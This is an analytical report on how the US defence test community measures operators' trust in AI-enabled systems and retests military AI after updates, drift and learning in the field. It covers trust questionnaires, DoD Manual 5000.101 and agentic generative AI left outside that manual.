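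In both samples, scores on the two factors also significantly predicted measures of other things that theory connects with trust. This makes it more likely that TOAST measures trust rather than, say, general cheerfulness. It doesn't establish that an operator with a high score will use a machine more, or use it well.

Testers can learn more from the scores on the two parts than from the overall average. Suppose one operator gives every understanding item a 7 and every performance item a 3, while another gives every understanding item a 2 and every performance item a 7. Both operators' ratings average 4.8. The first operator thinks the machine works badly and claims to know why. The second thinks it works well but barely understands it, and may be slow to notice when it goes wrong. Training might help the second operator, but the first may need a better machine.

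Porter and Fealing argue that people need to know both how a system should work and how well it performs, and that they tend to trust it too much or too little if they lack either. However, TOAST measures only whether operators believe they understand the machine. An operator could give every item a 7 and still be wrong about how the machine behaves in rain. A tester could check the operator's actual understanding by describing several situations and asking what the machine would do in each.

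### The older scale and its critics

The most widely used alternative is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed for the Air Force Research Laboratory in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published in a journal in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" (HRI Scale Database, *Trust in Automation*, 2025).

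IDA's researchers objected to wording of this kind. The summary of a lecture on TOAST, listed in *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting* (2019), criticises existing scales for treating machines like people and attributing intentions to fairly simple decision processes. According to the summary, operators were dissatisfied with such scales, which also produced worse data. A Doppler radar that misses a stationary tank has no intent to deceive, so a soldier asked to rate its underhandedness may pick a number at random or stop taking the form seriously.

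The older scale also has statistical problems. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that it skews answers towards positive ratings and that researchers had used it unaltered in at least 100 reports, so the bias may have affected many published results. It would especially affect a programme that compared its machine's score with a fixed pass mark, such as an average of 5. Comparing two machines on the same scale would be safer if the bias raised both scores equally.

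Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found that the original paper met only 6 of their 13 criteria for developing a scale. Jian and colleagues tested single words, then turned them into statements without explaining how, and may never have tested the statements. The paper also reported no test of reliability or validity.

Later researchers have supplied some of that evidence. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a set of four studies by Australian researchers, is the most favourable to the older scale. In the first two studies, 540 people read short descriptions of AI applications, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Some descriptions showed the application performing well or acting fairly, and others showed the opposite. Average trust differed between the good and bad versions by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. The answers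 were also highly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 (the maximum is normally 1).

Trust scores were also closely related to whether people said they would use the application. Together with age, education and other measures, they accounted for more than 70% of the variation in those intentions. But the participants had only read about the machines, and the researchers acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend. Scores were usually higher among people who tend to trust machines in general, but mostly not among those who tend to trust other people. This fits IDA's view that trust in machines differs from trust in people.

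The researchers also made a short version for situations where 12 questions would interrupt the work. It has three statements: the user is confident in the AI assistant, the assistant is reliable, and the user can trust it. None of them mentions deception or intent, so this version largely avoids IDA's objection. In two further studies, with 362 people in all, it predicted intentions about as well as the full scale.

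In a larger experiment, reported in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then complete the older scale. The results were less favourable. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, but that model fitted the answers poorly, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better. If trust and distrust are separate, an operator could trust a machine to find targets while remaining wary of harm from it, and a single average score would hide this combination.

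The Australian researchers also found two factors but kept using a single average. They note that the second factor could reflect how people respond to negatively worded questions rather than a separate attitude. Either explanation is hard to rule out with the same 12 statements, because all the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively.

TOAST doesn't mention deception, but all nine of its statements are favourable, so anyone who tends to agree with any statement will appear to trust the system. The older scale makes such people easier to find, since someone who rates a system as both highly deceptive and highly dependable probably isn't reading closely. Testers could add a few negative items to TOAST as a check, but rewording or extending a validated scale can change what it measures. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers often alter trust scales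 and rarely retest them.

### IDA's experiment with real choices

In April 2022, Porter and Fealing recommended TOAST for "any human using any system", including for predicting when operators would misuse a complex machine or fail to use it. That July, they published an experiment testing whether TOAST scores matched people's reliance when making real choices, and they found no match.

Porter and Fealing recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed results from 294 of them. The participants imagined working in a factory that sends bullets to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse for refilling. A simulated AI called Helper could do the sorting. Earlier research suggested that people stop trusting a system when its accuracy falls below about 70%, so Porter and Fealing gave half the participants a Helper that was right 90% of the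 time and gave the others one that was right 60% of the time. Half of each group read an explanation of how their Helper worked, and the rest read a text of similar length that didn't explain it.

In the first part, participants saw a closed box and a message about where Helper would send it. They could let Helper go ahead, or press a key, wait a second to see the object and sort it by hand. Each correct decision earned a point, and they had five minutes to get through up to 60 boxes. In the second part, they decided in advance whether they or Helper would sort the next four boxes. The penalty for each mistake varied from 1 to 100 points between groups of boxes. Participants completed TOAST before training, after the first part and at the end.

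TOAST scores did reflect poor performance in the first part, when they fell significantly among people with the 60% Helper but not among those with the 90% Helper. In the second part, they fell significantly in both groups, even though neither Helper had become less accurate. Participants may have disliked committing to four decisions at once, or the penalties may have made the same mistakes seem worse. Porter and Fealing suggested repeating the first part at the end to find out which.

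As the penalty rose, more people chose to sort by hand, though the share only ranged from 56% to 69%. Porter and Fealing calculated how strongly each participant's choice depended on the penalty and compared this with the participant's final TOAST score. The correlation was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. With 294 participants, even the largest relationship consistent with that result would explain only about 2% of the differences between people.

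Porter and Fealing suggest that the random order of penalties may have hidden a relationship. Someone who lost confidence after a 100-point penalty would have had a different experience from someone who began with a 1-point penalty, even if both people stopped using Helper at the same time.

A bigger problem is that the measure of reliance would give a score of zero both to a participant who always used Helper and to one who never used it, because the penalty changed neither person's choices. The experiment therefore shows that TOAST didn't predict how people respond to higher stakes, but not whether people with high TOAST scores use a machine more often. Counting the boxes each participant left to Helper would have tested that more directly.

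The penalty is also a poor guide to how much participants should rely on Helper. A participant who sorts 98% of boxes correctly by hand should make fewer mistakes than a Helper that is 90% accurate, whether the penalty for each mistake is 1 point or 100. A higher penalty only gives the participant more reason to make the effort of sorting by hand. To judge whether participants relied on Helper appropriately, testers would have to compare each participant's accuracy with Helper's.

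The results have other limits. Of the 419 people who started, 120 left early, and 63% of those who left had received the explanation of how Helper worked. The people who received the explanation and stayed may have been unusually patient or interested, which would complicate any conclusion about the value of explanations. Despite the missing correlation, Porter and Fealing concluded that widespread use of TOAST would help researchers predict how people will accept new autonomous systems. Their experiment gives more support to the narrower use of detecting that a group of users has noticed a machine performing badly.

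### Why more trust is not the goal

In *Developing AI Trust* (2024), a guide for testers, Yosef Razin of IDA and Kristen Alexander of the operational test office address several common mistakes about trust. They argue that a person should trust a machine only as much as it deserves, which they call calibrated trust. They point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximizing trust. A tester's job is to compare people's trust with the evidence for the machine's trustworthiness.

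Razin and Alexander's main example is the Patriot, an American air defence system that can engage targets automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and the ability to see that the supposed missiles were aircraft and stop the attacks. They didn't, because their training had taught them to trust the system when they should have questioned unusual reports.

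The Patriot's nine successful interceptions were evidence that it could hit missiles, but not that it could distinguish them from friendly aircraft. Before the war, testers had run a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, often with features the tests had lacked. A questionnaire given to operators after the ninth interception might well have found high trust, and a programme manager might have reported that as a good result.

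Razin and Alexander call it a myth that people will trust AI more if it is more transparent. If a machine performs badly, an accurate explanation of how it works should reduce trust. Explanations can also confuse operators or add to their workload, and an operator with too much to read may rely on the machine because there is no time to check it. Some users become more confident just because an explanation is present, without examining it, so a misleading explanation can raise trust as much as a good one.

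Fairer AI is not automatically more trusted. Fairness, meaning the avoidance of unwanted bias in data and results, may influence whether the public trusts the organisation that uses a system, but its effect on operators is less clear. Designers must also choose between mathematical definitions of fairness that can't all be satisfied at once, and a choice that pleases the public may not please commanders.

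Razin and Alexander recommend TOAST as a shorter questionnaire that can help explain why someone trusts a system. But their own account of trust is broader than TOAST's, with separate parts for confidence in a machine's ability, the expectation that it will follow rules and values, and the belief that it supports the user's goals. TOAST has no item, for example, on whether a weapon will respect the rules of engagement. The omission may matter less than it seems, since the three-item version of the older scale also lacks such an item, and its scores still differed between AI that acted fairly and AI that didn't. Even so, a commander couldn't tell from a low TOAST score whether the soldiers were worried about accuracy or about law.

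Razin and Alexander advise testers to measure trust by combining questionnaires with observations of behaviour and, where useful, physical signs of stress. Questionnaires capture only what people are aware of. If an operator says they trust an alarm but checks every alert by eye, testers should find out why. The operator may be following procedure, or may have learned something about the alarm that is hard to put into words.

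### Questionnaires for soldiers

Army researchers Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that TOAST and similar general questionnaires miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle. Most validation of these questionnaires had used civilians or young military personnel with little operational experience. The Army team collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot.

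The team's own questionnaire compares the machine with a "battle buddy". It includes questions about staying concealed, protecting a flank and avoiding fire on friendly troops, which a soldier could probably judge more easily than whether a system performs consistently. The team analysed the answers and found four factors, one of which made little sense. Some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once. The team concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust.

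The result illustrates a common choice in operational testing between validated scales and custom surveys. A validated scale has known properties but may leave out what matters about a particular weapon. Testers can write a custom survey to cover that, but it may not measure anything reliably. According to a 2024 summary in the Test Science Research Document Library, testers still use custom surveys widely, although current best practice favours validated ones. A programme could use TOAST to compare its system with others and add a few specific questions to find out what needs fixing.

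*Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) uses questions written for a particular machine and task. The resulting measure, responsivity, is meant to help test engineers quickly judge how well an AI system supports people's work in that setting. In a pilot, a more responsive system received higher, less variable scores, and the specific questions were easier to interpret. Some participants also appeared to have copied and pasted answers, a problem that can affect online samples whichever scale researchers use.

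### Months of use and combat

A questionnaire given after a short test may measure the trust of an operator who has never seen the system fail. Suppose an alarm misses one threat in 500. An operator who meets 50 threats during a test has a 90% chance of seeing no misses. If the same operator later meets 20 threats a day, the alarm will miss one every 25 days on average. The questionnaire can't show whether the operator will respond to the first miss by watching more closely, ignoring the alarm or assuming it was a fluke.

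In its 2022 experiment, IDA assumed that people eventually settle into a stable level of reliance. On average, participants did so after about 15 boxes, but 12% never did. Participants' TOAST scores fell again in the second part, when the task and penalties changed. Stable reliance in one five-minute task is therefore weak evidence that reliance will remain stable over a six-month deployment, when the missions, crew and software may all change.

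Razin and Alexander instead describe trust as something that keeps changing with experience. People often trust a new technology too much at first. A serious failure can then put them off it for good, and a fault in one function may reduce their trust in others that work well. After a long run of success, operators who rarely find a mistake may stop looking. Testers can observe some of this by repeating a short questionnaire. During a three-week Army exercise, Mezzacappa and colleagues surveyed soldiers before and after their training on an armed drone, after platoon missions, and after company missions. Three weeks is much better than five minutes, but it is probably too short for boredom and habit to have their full effect.

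Combat is even harder to reproduce. In each part of IDA's experiment, participants could lose a 50-cent bonus for poor results. The Army's force-on-force exercise used simulated munitions, and its live-fire event used targets that didn't move or shoot back. The live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken. The breakdowns were informative about the drones, but they left the soldiers with little experience of relying on them.

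Testers also can't assume that fear simply reduces trust. Razin and Alexander cite experiments in which people followed a robot guide during a simulated emergency after watching it make dangerous mistakes. Some people may follow a machine under stress even if they don't trust it. A soldier who gave an aid a low score on a quiet range might therefore accept everything it suggested under fire, because there was no time to do anything else.

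Tests with heavy workloads, short deadlines and deliberately false alerts would give some idea of how operators behave under pressure. Once the system is fielded, it could log whether operators accepted or overrode each alert. Judging those decisions would still require knowing which alerts were real, and there may be no reliable record of that after a battle.

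## Systems that change after fielding

Operators learn when to doubt a machine from experience with one version of it, in the conditions they happen to meet, and both the version and the conditions can change. Developers release new software, an enemy hides its trucks under different netting, and some machines keep learning in use. Any of these changes can make some earlier test results misleading, but seldom all of them.

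### Which test results still count

When developers release a new version, everyone at least knows when the system changed. If they retrain the model that a ground robot uses to recognise vehicles, earlier test results still count for parts they left alone, such as the brakes. But every earlier result for the model is in doubt, even for vehicles that the old version never missed, because retraining can shift values throughout the model. Engineers can often trace which functions an edit to hand-written software will affect, but they can't trace the effects of retraining in the same way.

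A new release can change a system's behaviour without any retraining. For instance, developers may compress a model to fit a smaller computer. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI requires testers to consider how compression affects the system.

Drift occurs when a model stays the same but its operating conditions change. The robot's results still hold for the conditions in which testers obtained them, and sometimes they are enough to predict its performance in new ones. If testers measured its performance in snow, they can predict the effect of a snowier winter without new tests. But they can't predict how it will handle the new netting if no test included anything like it.

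Drift is hardest to notice when the right answer changes. If an allied army starts driving captured enemy trucks, the robot's images and outputs look the same as before, but a label of "hostile" that was correct in the test is now a dangerous mistake. The old results still describe what the robot will do, but testers have to score them again using the new correct answers.

A learning system changes itself, and each copy may change differently. Suppose an army sends ten identical jammers to ten places, and each keeps whatever works against the radars it encounters. Six months later, the jammers may differ so much that a test of one reveals little about the other nine. The original test results still apply to the hardware and to any limit that learning can't alter, such as a separate circuit that blocks transmission on friendly frequencies. Tests of the learning process also remain somewhat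 useful if they covered the kinds of radar that the jammers later encountered.

A programme can avoid much of this by collecting data in the field but doing the learning elsewhere. The jammers would record what they encountered, and developers would retrain a single model, test it and release it to all ten. Adaptation would be slower, because a jammer could no longer adjust to an unfamiliar radar mid-mission.

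### IDA's case for testing without an end

In their 2016 paper on evidence-based licensure, Tate and colleagues argued that adaptive autonomous systems may in practice have no "end of test phase", particularly if they learn. Data from units in service could affect the licences of systems not yet fielded, and later range tests could affect the licences of units already in service. They expected this to require better coordination between test organisations and their data systems.

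A learning system would need further tests to keep its licence. Tate and colleagues suggest holding them at fixed intervals, in response to events, or both. Fixed intervals are simple to administer but leave gaps. If an authority recertifies a jammer every 90 days, and the jammer learns a faulty behaviour at a random time, it will operate with that behaviour for 45 days on average before the next test, which may not detect it.

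Run-time monitoring could shorten the wait. A monitor would compare the machine's decisions with a normative oracle during use, and the authority could recall the unit for retesting if the mismatch grew. If the retest supported only a narrower licence, the service might be able to reset the unit to the state in which it was fielded. Monitoring works for behaviour that a program can score immediately, such as how often a robot gets stuck or strays from its path. To count how often the robot mistakes a tractor for a tank, a monitor would need a more accurate way to tell them apart, and the robot itself should already be using any such method.

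Tate and colleagues want such monitors in the design from the start, because adding them late could make it harder to achieve good performance and to establish confidence in the system. They also suggest building the learning in tiers, with the more sophisticated, harder-to-license kinds at the top. For example, an authority might let a jammer choose among ten tested techniques long before letting it develop new ones.

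Relicensing a system after every design change requires what the paper calls a "double effort", and the licensing can easily take longer than the change. For example, engineers might need two weeks to correct a drone's navigation software, but showing 99% reliability again would take 299 flights without a failure, or 30 days at ten flights a day. A programme with monthly releases would finish testing each version at about the time the next one replaced it.

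The paper therefore calls for research on efficient regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Authorities also lack a theory for combining old evidence with new, so they must choose between repeating all the tests and accepting the developer's account of what the change affects. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that existing methods could not yet support fielding autonomous systems that learn.

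### The 2023 workshop and the gaps that remained

By 2023, testing weapons "built to change over time" was one of the operational test office's five stated aims. IDA supported a workshop on the subject that August. The frameworks presented there included SEPTAR. A team at MITRE, another non-profit that runs research centers for the government, developed it for the developmental test office, with input from IDA, the operational test office, the Chief Digital and AI Office and several universities.

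SEPTAR mainly argues for planning early. According to Pomales (2023), its recommendations should make AI-enabled systems more likely to arrive on time, stay within budget and perform their missions. It also argues that understanding how developers built a system helps with later testing. After an update, for example, testers who knew that the developers had added thousands of pictures of snow and removed some of desert would have a good idea of where to look for new failures, though they would still need to check elsewhere.

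Even with better planning, testers still have to decide how much testing a changed system needs. Two months after the workshop, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) set out the operational test office's research priorities, which were fairly basic. The office still had to define adequate testing for an AI-enabled system, and what a test programme should require of systems that change, "potentially in real time". It also needed new measures of performance and ethics, and requirements for red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

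Alexander identified the risk that the armed services would field AI before testers could define and carry out adequate tests of it. She proposed a single framework that would match the amount of testing to the risk. The office planned to try it first on an uncrewed underwater vehicle, and its other pilot cases included a light robotic combat vehicle and an electronic-warfare system. For systems already in service, the plan listed monitoring, detecting shifts in conditions, and re-engineering.

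In slides from November 2023, Freeman (2023) likewise said that testing lasts until a system is retired, and that testers still needed methods for monitoring systems and deciding which events should trigger an independent test. The operational test office sponsored research on these problems by her group at Virginia Tech. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) covers that work, which included digital twins (simulations updated to match a real system) and a case study of electronic warfare.

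### Four data sets in the 2024 manual

In December 2024, the operational test office issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which sets rules on many of these points. The manual extends operational testing of AI beyond fielding but excludes some advanced types of AI for now. Several of its rules resemble the 2016 proposals, but it does not mention IDA.

The manual requires programmes to manage four kinds of data set.

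| Data set | Purpose | Can developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking the model's progress and choosing its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance in operational conditions | No |

The independent set must not share any examples with the other sets. It must include both new situations and ones like those in training, and allow for faulty inputs. For example, a robot's independent set might contain familiar trucks, trucks under a kind of netting the developers never used, and some images from a cracked lens. The programme and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data.

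Keeping the set secret is harder when a system has many versions. Developers need to know what went wrong, but each failure testers describe reveals something about the hidden set. A programme with 1,000 hidden scenarios that reveals 200 of them after each update will run out after five updates. The manual lets programmes expand the independent set over time, which helps if somebody keeps collecting new material. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a briefing by the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), similarly warns from experience that programmes will "almost certainly" split their data wrongly the first time and should save some for later.

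A large test set can still be inadequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will work. One check it gives as an example is whether features interact in the data as they do in real operations. A set with plenty of snow and darkness, but no snow at night, would fail that check.

### Measures of the human and the machine

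For the manual's human-machine measures, testers have to assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the range of conditions it was built for. They also have to assess whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Other measures include how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something nobody intended, how fast it responds, how much work it can handle, its usability and instructions, and the user's confidence in it.

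Predictability is the measure most likely to fall after an update. A crew that could predict the old version well might at first find a better version harder to predict. The manual requires programmes to say in advance which measures of effectiveness and suitability they will re-evaluate during the system's life, and a programme could include predictability among them. The manual does not explicitly require testers to repeat the human-machine measures after every release.

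### Monitoring, triggers and going back

Before testing begins, the programme's overall test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system and spotting changes in its design or surroundings that may require more tests. The programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger those tests after fielding. Detailed test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during a test event, and how any change in performance relates to earlier tests. Test organisations must make it possible to detect drift promptly and automate repeat testing as far as they can.

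The manual doesn't specify how large a fall in accuracy should trigger a retest, or how soon the retest should follow. A single threshold for every system would make little sense, since a two-point fall might be trivial in a program that sorts maintenance records but alarming in one that identifies aircraft. But whoever sets the trigger also has a budget and a schedule to protect, and a strict trigger threatens both. The operational test office reviews the test strategy for systems on its oversight list, so it could object to a trigger that was too lax.

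Test organisations must also support ways to alert operators, disengage the system, or return it to a safer mode or an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version works well after a bad release, because that version has test results and operators who know it, but it works poorly against drift. If the enemy has changed its netting, last year's model will probably perform no better than this year's. Resetting a learning system removes useful learning as well as unwanted behaviour. In each case, the earlier licence is valid only if the conditions it was granted under still hold.

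The manual appears to be unchanged. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed it with its original date and no change number. The department issued a separate manual on cyber testing in February 2026 without altering this one. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no change to the parent instruction between December 2024 and April 2026.

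### An update tested on 200 scenarios

Suppose an aid that identifies vehicles passes 190 of 200 scenarios from the independent set, then passes 192 after an update. The results for individual scenarios are very different, but the pass rate has only gone from 95% to 96%, so a manager who read only the summary would conclude that hardly anything had changed.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
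|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 182 | 8 | 190 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

The update corrected all ten of the old failures but introduced eight new ones, so the aid now fails only in scenarios that the old version handled correctly. The two versions' results differ only in these 18 scenarios. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to eight would occur about 81% of the time, so there is no real evidence of an improvement.

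If the operators had learned to recognise the ten bad situations and handled them correctly by hand, they and the aid together got all 200 scenarios right. After the update, the same operators rely on the aid in the eight situations where it now fails, so the team gets 192 right, eight fewer than before, even though the aid alone gets two more right.

Real operators would not have caught all ten failures. If they caught *k* of them, the team's old score was 190 + *k*, so the update leaves the team worse off if *k* is more than two. This assumes that operators catch none of the new failures. They would eventually learn to catch some, but without a warning they would have to learn from mistakes.

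The update could also make a licence outdated. Suppose the ten old failures all happened in heavy rain, which accounted for 20 of the 200 scenarios, and the authority had responded by licensing the aid for every other kind of weather. The old version passed all 180 scenarios covered by that licence. If the eight new failures are all in dry weather, the new version fails in 4.4% of those scenarios. The authority would have to revise the licence, even though the developers could truthfully report that they had fixed the problem with rain.

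The failures may instead be random. A system that occasionally fails for no apparent reason will fail in different scenarios each time, with or without an update. If eight failures fell at random among the 200 scenarios, there would be a 66% chance that none matched any of the old ten. Testers can check by running both versions several times on the 18 scenarios where either version failed. If each version keeps failing in the same scenarios, the weak points have moved and operators need to know where. If the failures change from run to run, operators never had any weak points to learn, and the eight new failures are no reason to reject the update.

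A rule based only on the pass rate would allow this update. A better rule would also limit the number of failures in scenarios that the old version passed, and require someone to examine those failures before release. The manual's requirement to relate changes in performance to earlier tests seems to support such a rule. Testers can meet that requirement only if they kept the result of every scenario as well as the total, and can still run the old version.

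### Who would collect the field data

The manual divides the work after fielding among several parties. The program manager plans how data will reach the developers as missions change. Test organisations record unexpected outcomes and look for drift. The trusted agent helps keep the test sets up to date. None of them is likely to be present when a deployed unit uses the system, and the manual does not specify who in that unit should record whether the system was right.

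Software can do part of the job unaided by comparing incoming images with the training data and raising an alert if, say, they have become much darker. The Chief Digital and AI Office's testing tools include a library for measuring this kind of difference. The comparison doesn't require the correct answers for the new images, but it can't show whether performance has suffered. A model may still handle dark images well, or it may fail on captured trucks that look exactly like those in its training data.

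Measuring performance requires cases in which somebody has confirmed the right answer. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, takes about 150 such cases. A unit that could confirm five a day would need a month. In a quiet month it might not have five cases a day, and in battle it would have little time to confirm them.

### How fast retesting can run

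The speed of a retest depends on how much of the system it includes. At one minute per simulated scenario, a computer can run all 200 in under three and a half hours. The Chief Digital and AI Office recommends connecting tests to the software that trains and releases models, so that its tools can run a model's test plan automatically. The office considers this especially relevant as developers retrain models more often.

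Testing takes longer when it involves people. A crew that spent five minutes on each of the 200 scenarios would need about 17 hours, or two to three working days, and testers would want several crews. The 299 live flights in the drone example would take a month, and a single failure would extend the test to 473 flights and about seven weeks.

The fastest retest, of the model alone, would therefore have missed the update's worst effect, the fall from 200 to 192, which only a test with operators could show. It would have shown a rise from 190 to 192. The Chief Digital and AI Office has separate testing frameworks for the model, its integration into a system, the people who use it, and operations. In 2024 its shared tools covered only the model, and concentrated on software that classifies images or detects objects in them.

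A sensible compromise would be to run the automatic test on every release and use the results to decide when to bring in a crew. Eight new failures in familiar situations would be a good reason to bring one in. There would be little reason to if an update changed no results in 200 scenarios, although a test of that size could easily miss a change that affects one situation in a thousand.

### Whether programmes do it

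It is hard to find a fielded military system whose programme has published the whole sequence, from the trigger through the retest to the decision about the new version. Secrecy explains some of this, since an enemy could use a list of a weapon's new weak points. The Chief Digital and AI Office's lessons come from helping real programmes test AI, and they include practical advice such as expecting to replace the first set of measures. But its briefing names no programme that has retested a fielded system, and Alexander's pilot cases were plans for developing methods.

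In 2023 a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had largely tested AI with ad hoc procedures and no formal guidance, which made its methods hard for the committee to assess. The manual has since provided formal guidance, but the work also needs people and money. The committee described earlier testing as notoriously under-resourced and expected AI to require much more investment.

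The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). If each were updated once a quarter, there would be 1,512 releases a year. By comparison, the operational test office approved 87 test plans in fiscal year 2025. Many of the uses are probably too minor to need its approval, but someone would still have to decide which updates mattered. The department's January 2026 strategy prioritizes faster AI development, which is likely to mean more releases.

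GAO also found problems with staffing and collaboration in the Chief Digital and AI Office's work on responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. It recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define roles in the forum where officials settle responsible AI issues. These findings are relevant to retesting because reliability is one of the department's responsible AI principles, and the 2024 manual defines it to include testing throughout a system's life.

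Officials acknowledge that weapons and other projects don't always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). This finding concerns the guidelines in general and does not establish how many programmes skip retests. The projects GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, and an enemy has good reason to change what those systems detect.

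## Types of AI the methods do not cover

The projects GAO examined for its October 2026 report also included agentic AI, which works through a task in several steps and chooses each step itself. Most such agents run on language models, a form of generative AI. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI does not apply to generative AI, which the department has since given to most of its workforce.

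### The exclusion in the 2024 manual

Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until procedures for testing them mature. The Department of Defense wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, which it considers the most mature area for operational testing.

Supervised learning is training on labelled examples, such as infrared images of tanks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. For example, a simulated drone could learn to land by earning points for gentle touchdowns. Generative AI produces new text, images or other material that resembles its training data. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word.

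The manual doesn't define the excluded types, so it can be hard to tell which systems it covers. It covers a frozen model that recognises vehicles, but it is unclear whether it still would if the developers used reinforcement learning for the last stage of training. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests a way to avoid this problem. It recommends identifying systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test and maintain, rather than by broad definitions of AI or what vendors report. Testers would then check whether a system's output varies or its training data are unknown, whatever the developers call it.

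The law requires operational testing of major weapons whatever software they contain, so the exclusion does not exempt them. It does mean that the manual's specific rules, such as those on hidden test data and triggers for retesting, do not apply. A test team could still follow these rules voluntarily. One even seems to have been written with generative AI in mind, since planners following it must allow for hallucinations, meaning output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

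The department's 2025 guidebook for developmental testing also leaves generative AI to a later edition. Jordan and Sparrow of IDA presented the guidebook in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) and asked people who work on test ranges for comments to help with the second edition. DAU's log of policy changes, which runs to April 2026, lists only the first edition.

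### What the department is using in the meantime

In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects, at least three of which depend on generative AI. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Enterprise Agents is for office work, and Agent Network is for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack.

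More than 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil in its first six months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the Department of War (2026). If testers spent one hour on each of 200,000 agents, the work would take about 110 staff-years, nearly as much as the annual programme of IDA's Operational Evaluation Division. Most of these agents probably do minor jobs and don't need an operational test, but someone has to identify the ones that do.

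The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive the manual's rules, but not the law on testing major weapons. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and oversees the developmental test office. GAO notes that the Chief Digital and AI Office has also reported to the under secretary since August 2025. The operational test office still does not.

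The strategy does call for a kind of testing. Operators are to try new AI in the field and send back comments within days, and the Chief Digital and AI Office is to measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Future funding will depend mainly on these measures. Usage is easy to count but is weak evidence of quality, because an officer who accepts everything an agent writes will use it more than one who checks it. Effects on missions would be much better evidence, if the office can separate the agent's contribution from other causes.

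### An agent that helps to plan a river crossing

Suppose a brigade's staff uses a language-model agent to help plan a river crossing. The agent reads orders, terrain reports and maintenance records, looks up how much weight each bridge can carry, drafts three plans and estimates the fuel and time each would need. Officers choose a plan and correct it, and the agent can't send orders.

The methods that IDA developed, and the manual's rules, rest on four premises:

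1. The thing tested stays the same.
2. Someone can say what good behaviour is.
3. The test data are new to the system.
4. Behaviour in a test represents behaviour in use.

An aid that recognises vehicles can meet all of these reasonably well between updates. The planning agent has more trouble.

### A model that changes within weeks

The premise that the system stays the same does not hold under the January strategy. The Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with vendors for their newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a main criterion when it buys models. But Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that authorising software to run on a military network routinely takes three to six months.

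Besides the model, the agent's standing instructions, its collection of documents and the tools it can call all affect its plans, and any of them can change quickly. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025), Karen O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, recommends holding the whole system fixed during a test and repeating the test whenever the system changes. Between runs, testers also have to clear the agent's record of earlier exchanges, or the plan for one crossing may influence the next.

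This failure comes from policy more than technology. Developers can freeze a language model as easily as any other kind of model, and the brigade could keep the version that passed its tests until a newer one had also passed. The department would then have to give up its 30-day target for that use.

### Judging a plan without an answer key

The methods assume that someone can say what good behaviour is. That assumption is weaker for plans, because there may be several good ways to cross a river. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) asks whether an output is acceptable instead of whether it is correct. The distinction was meant for image generators, but it suits plans as well.

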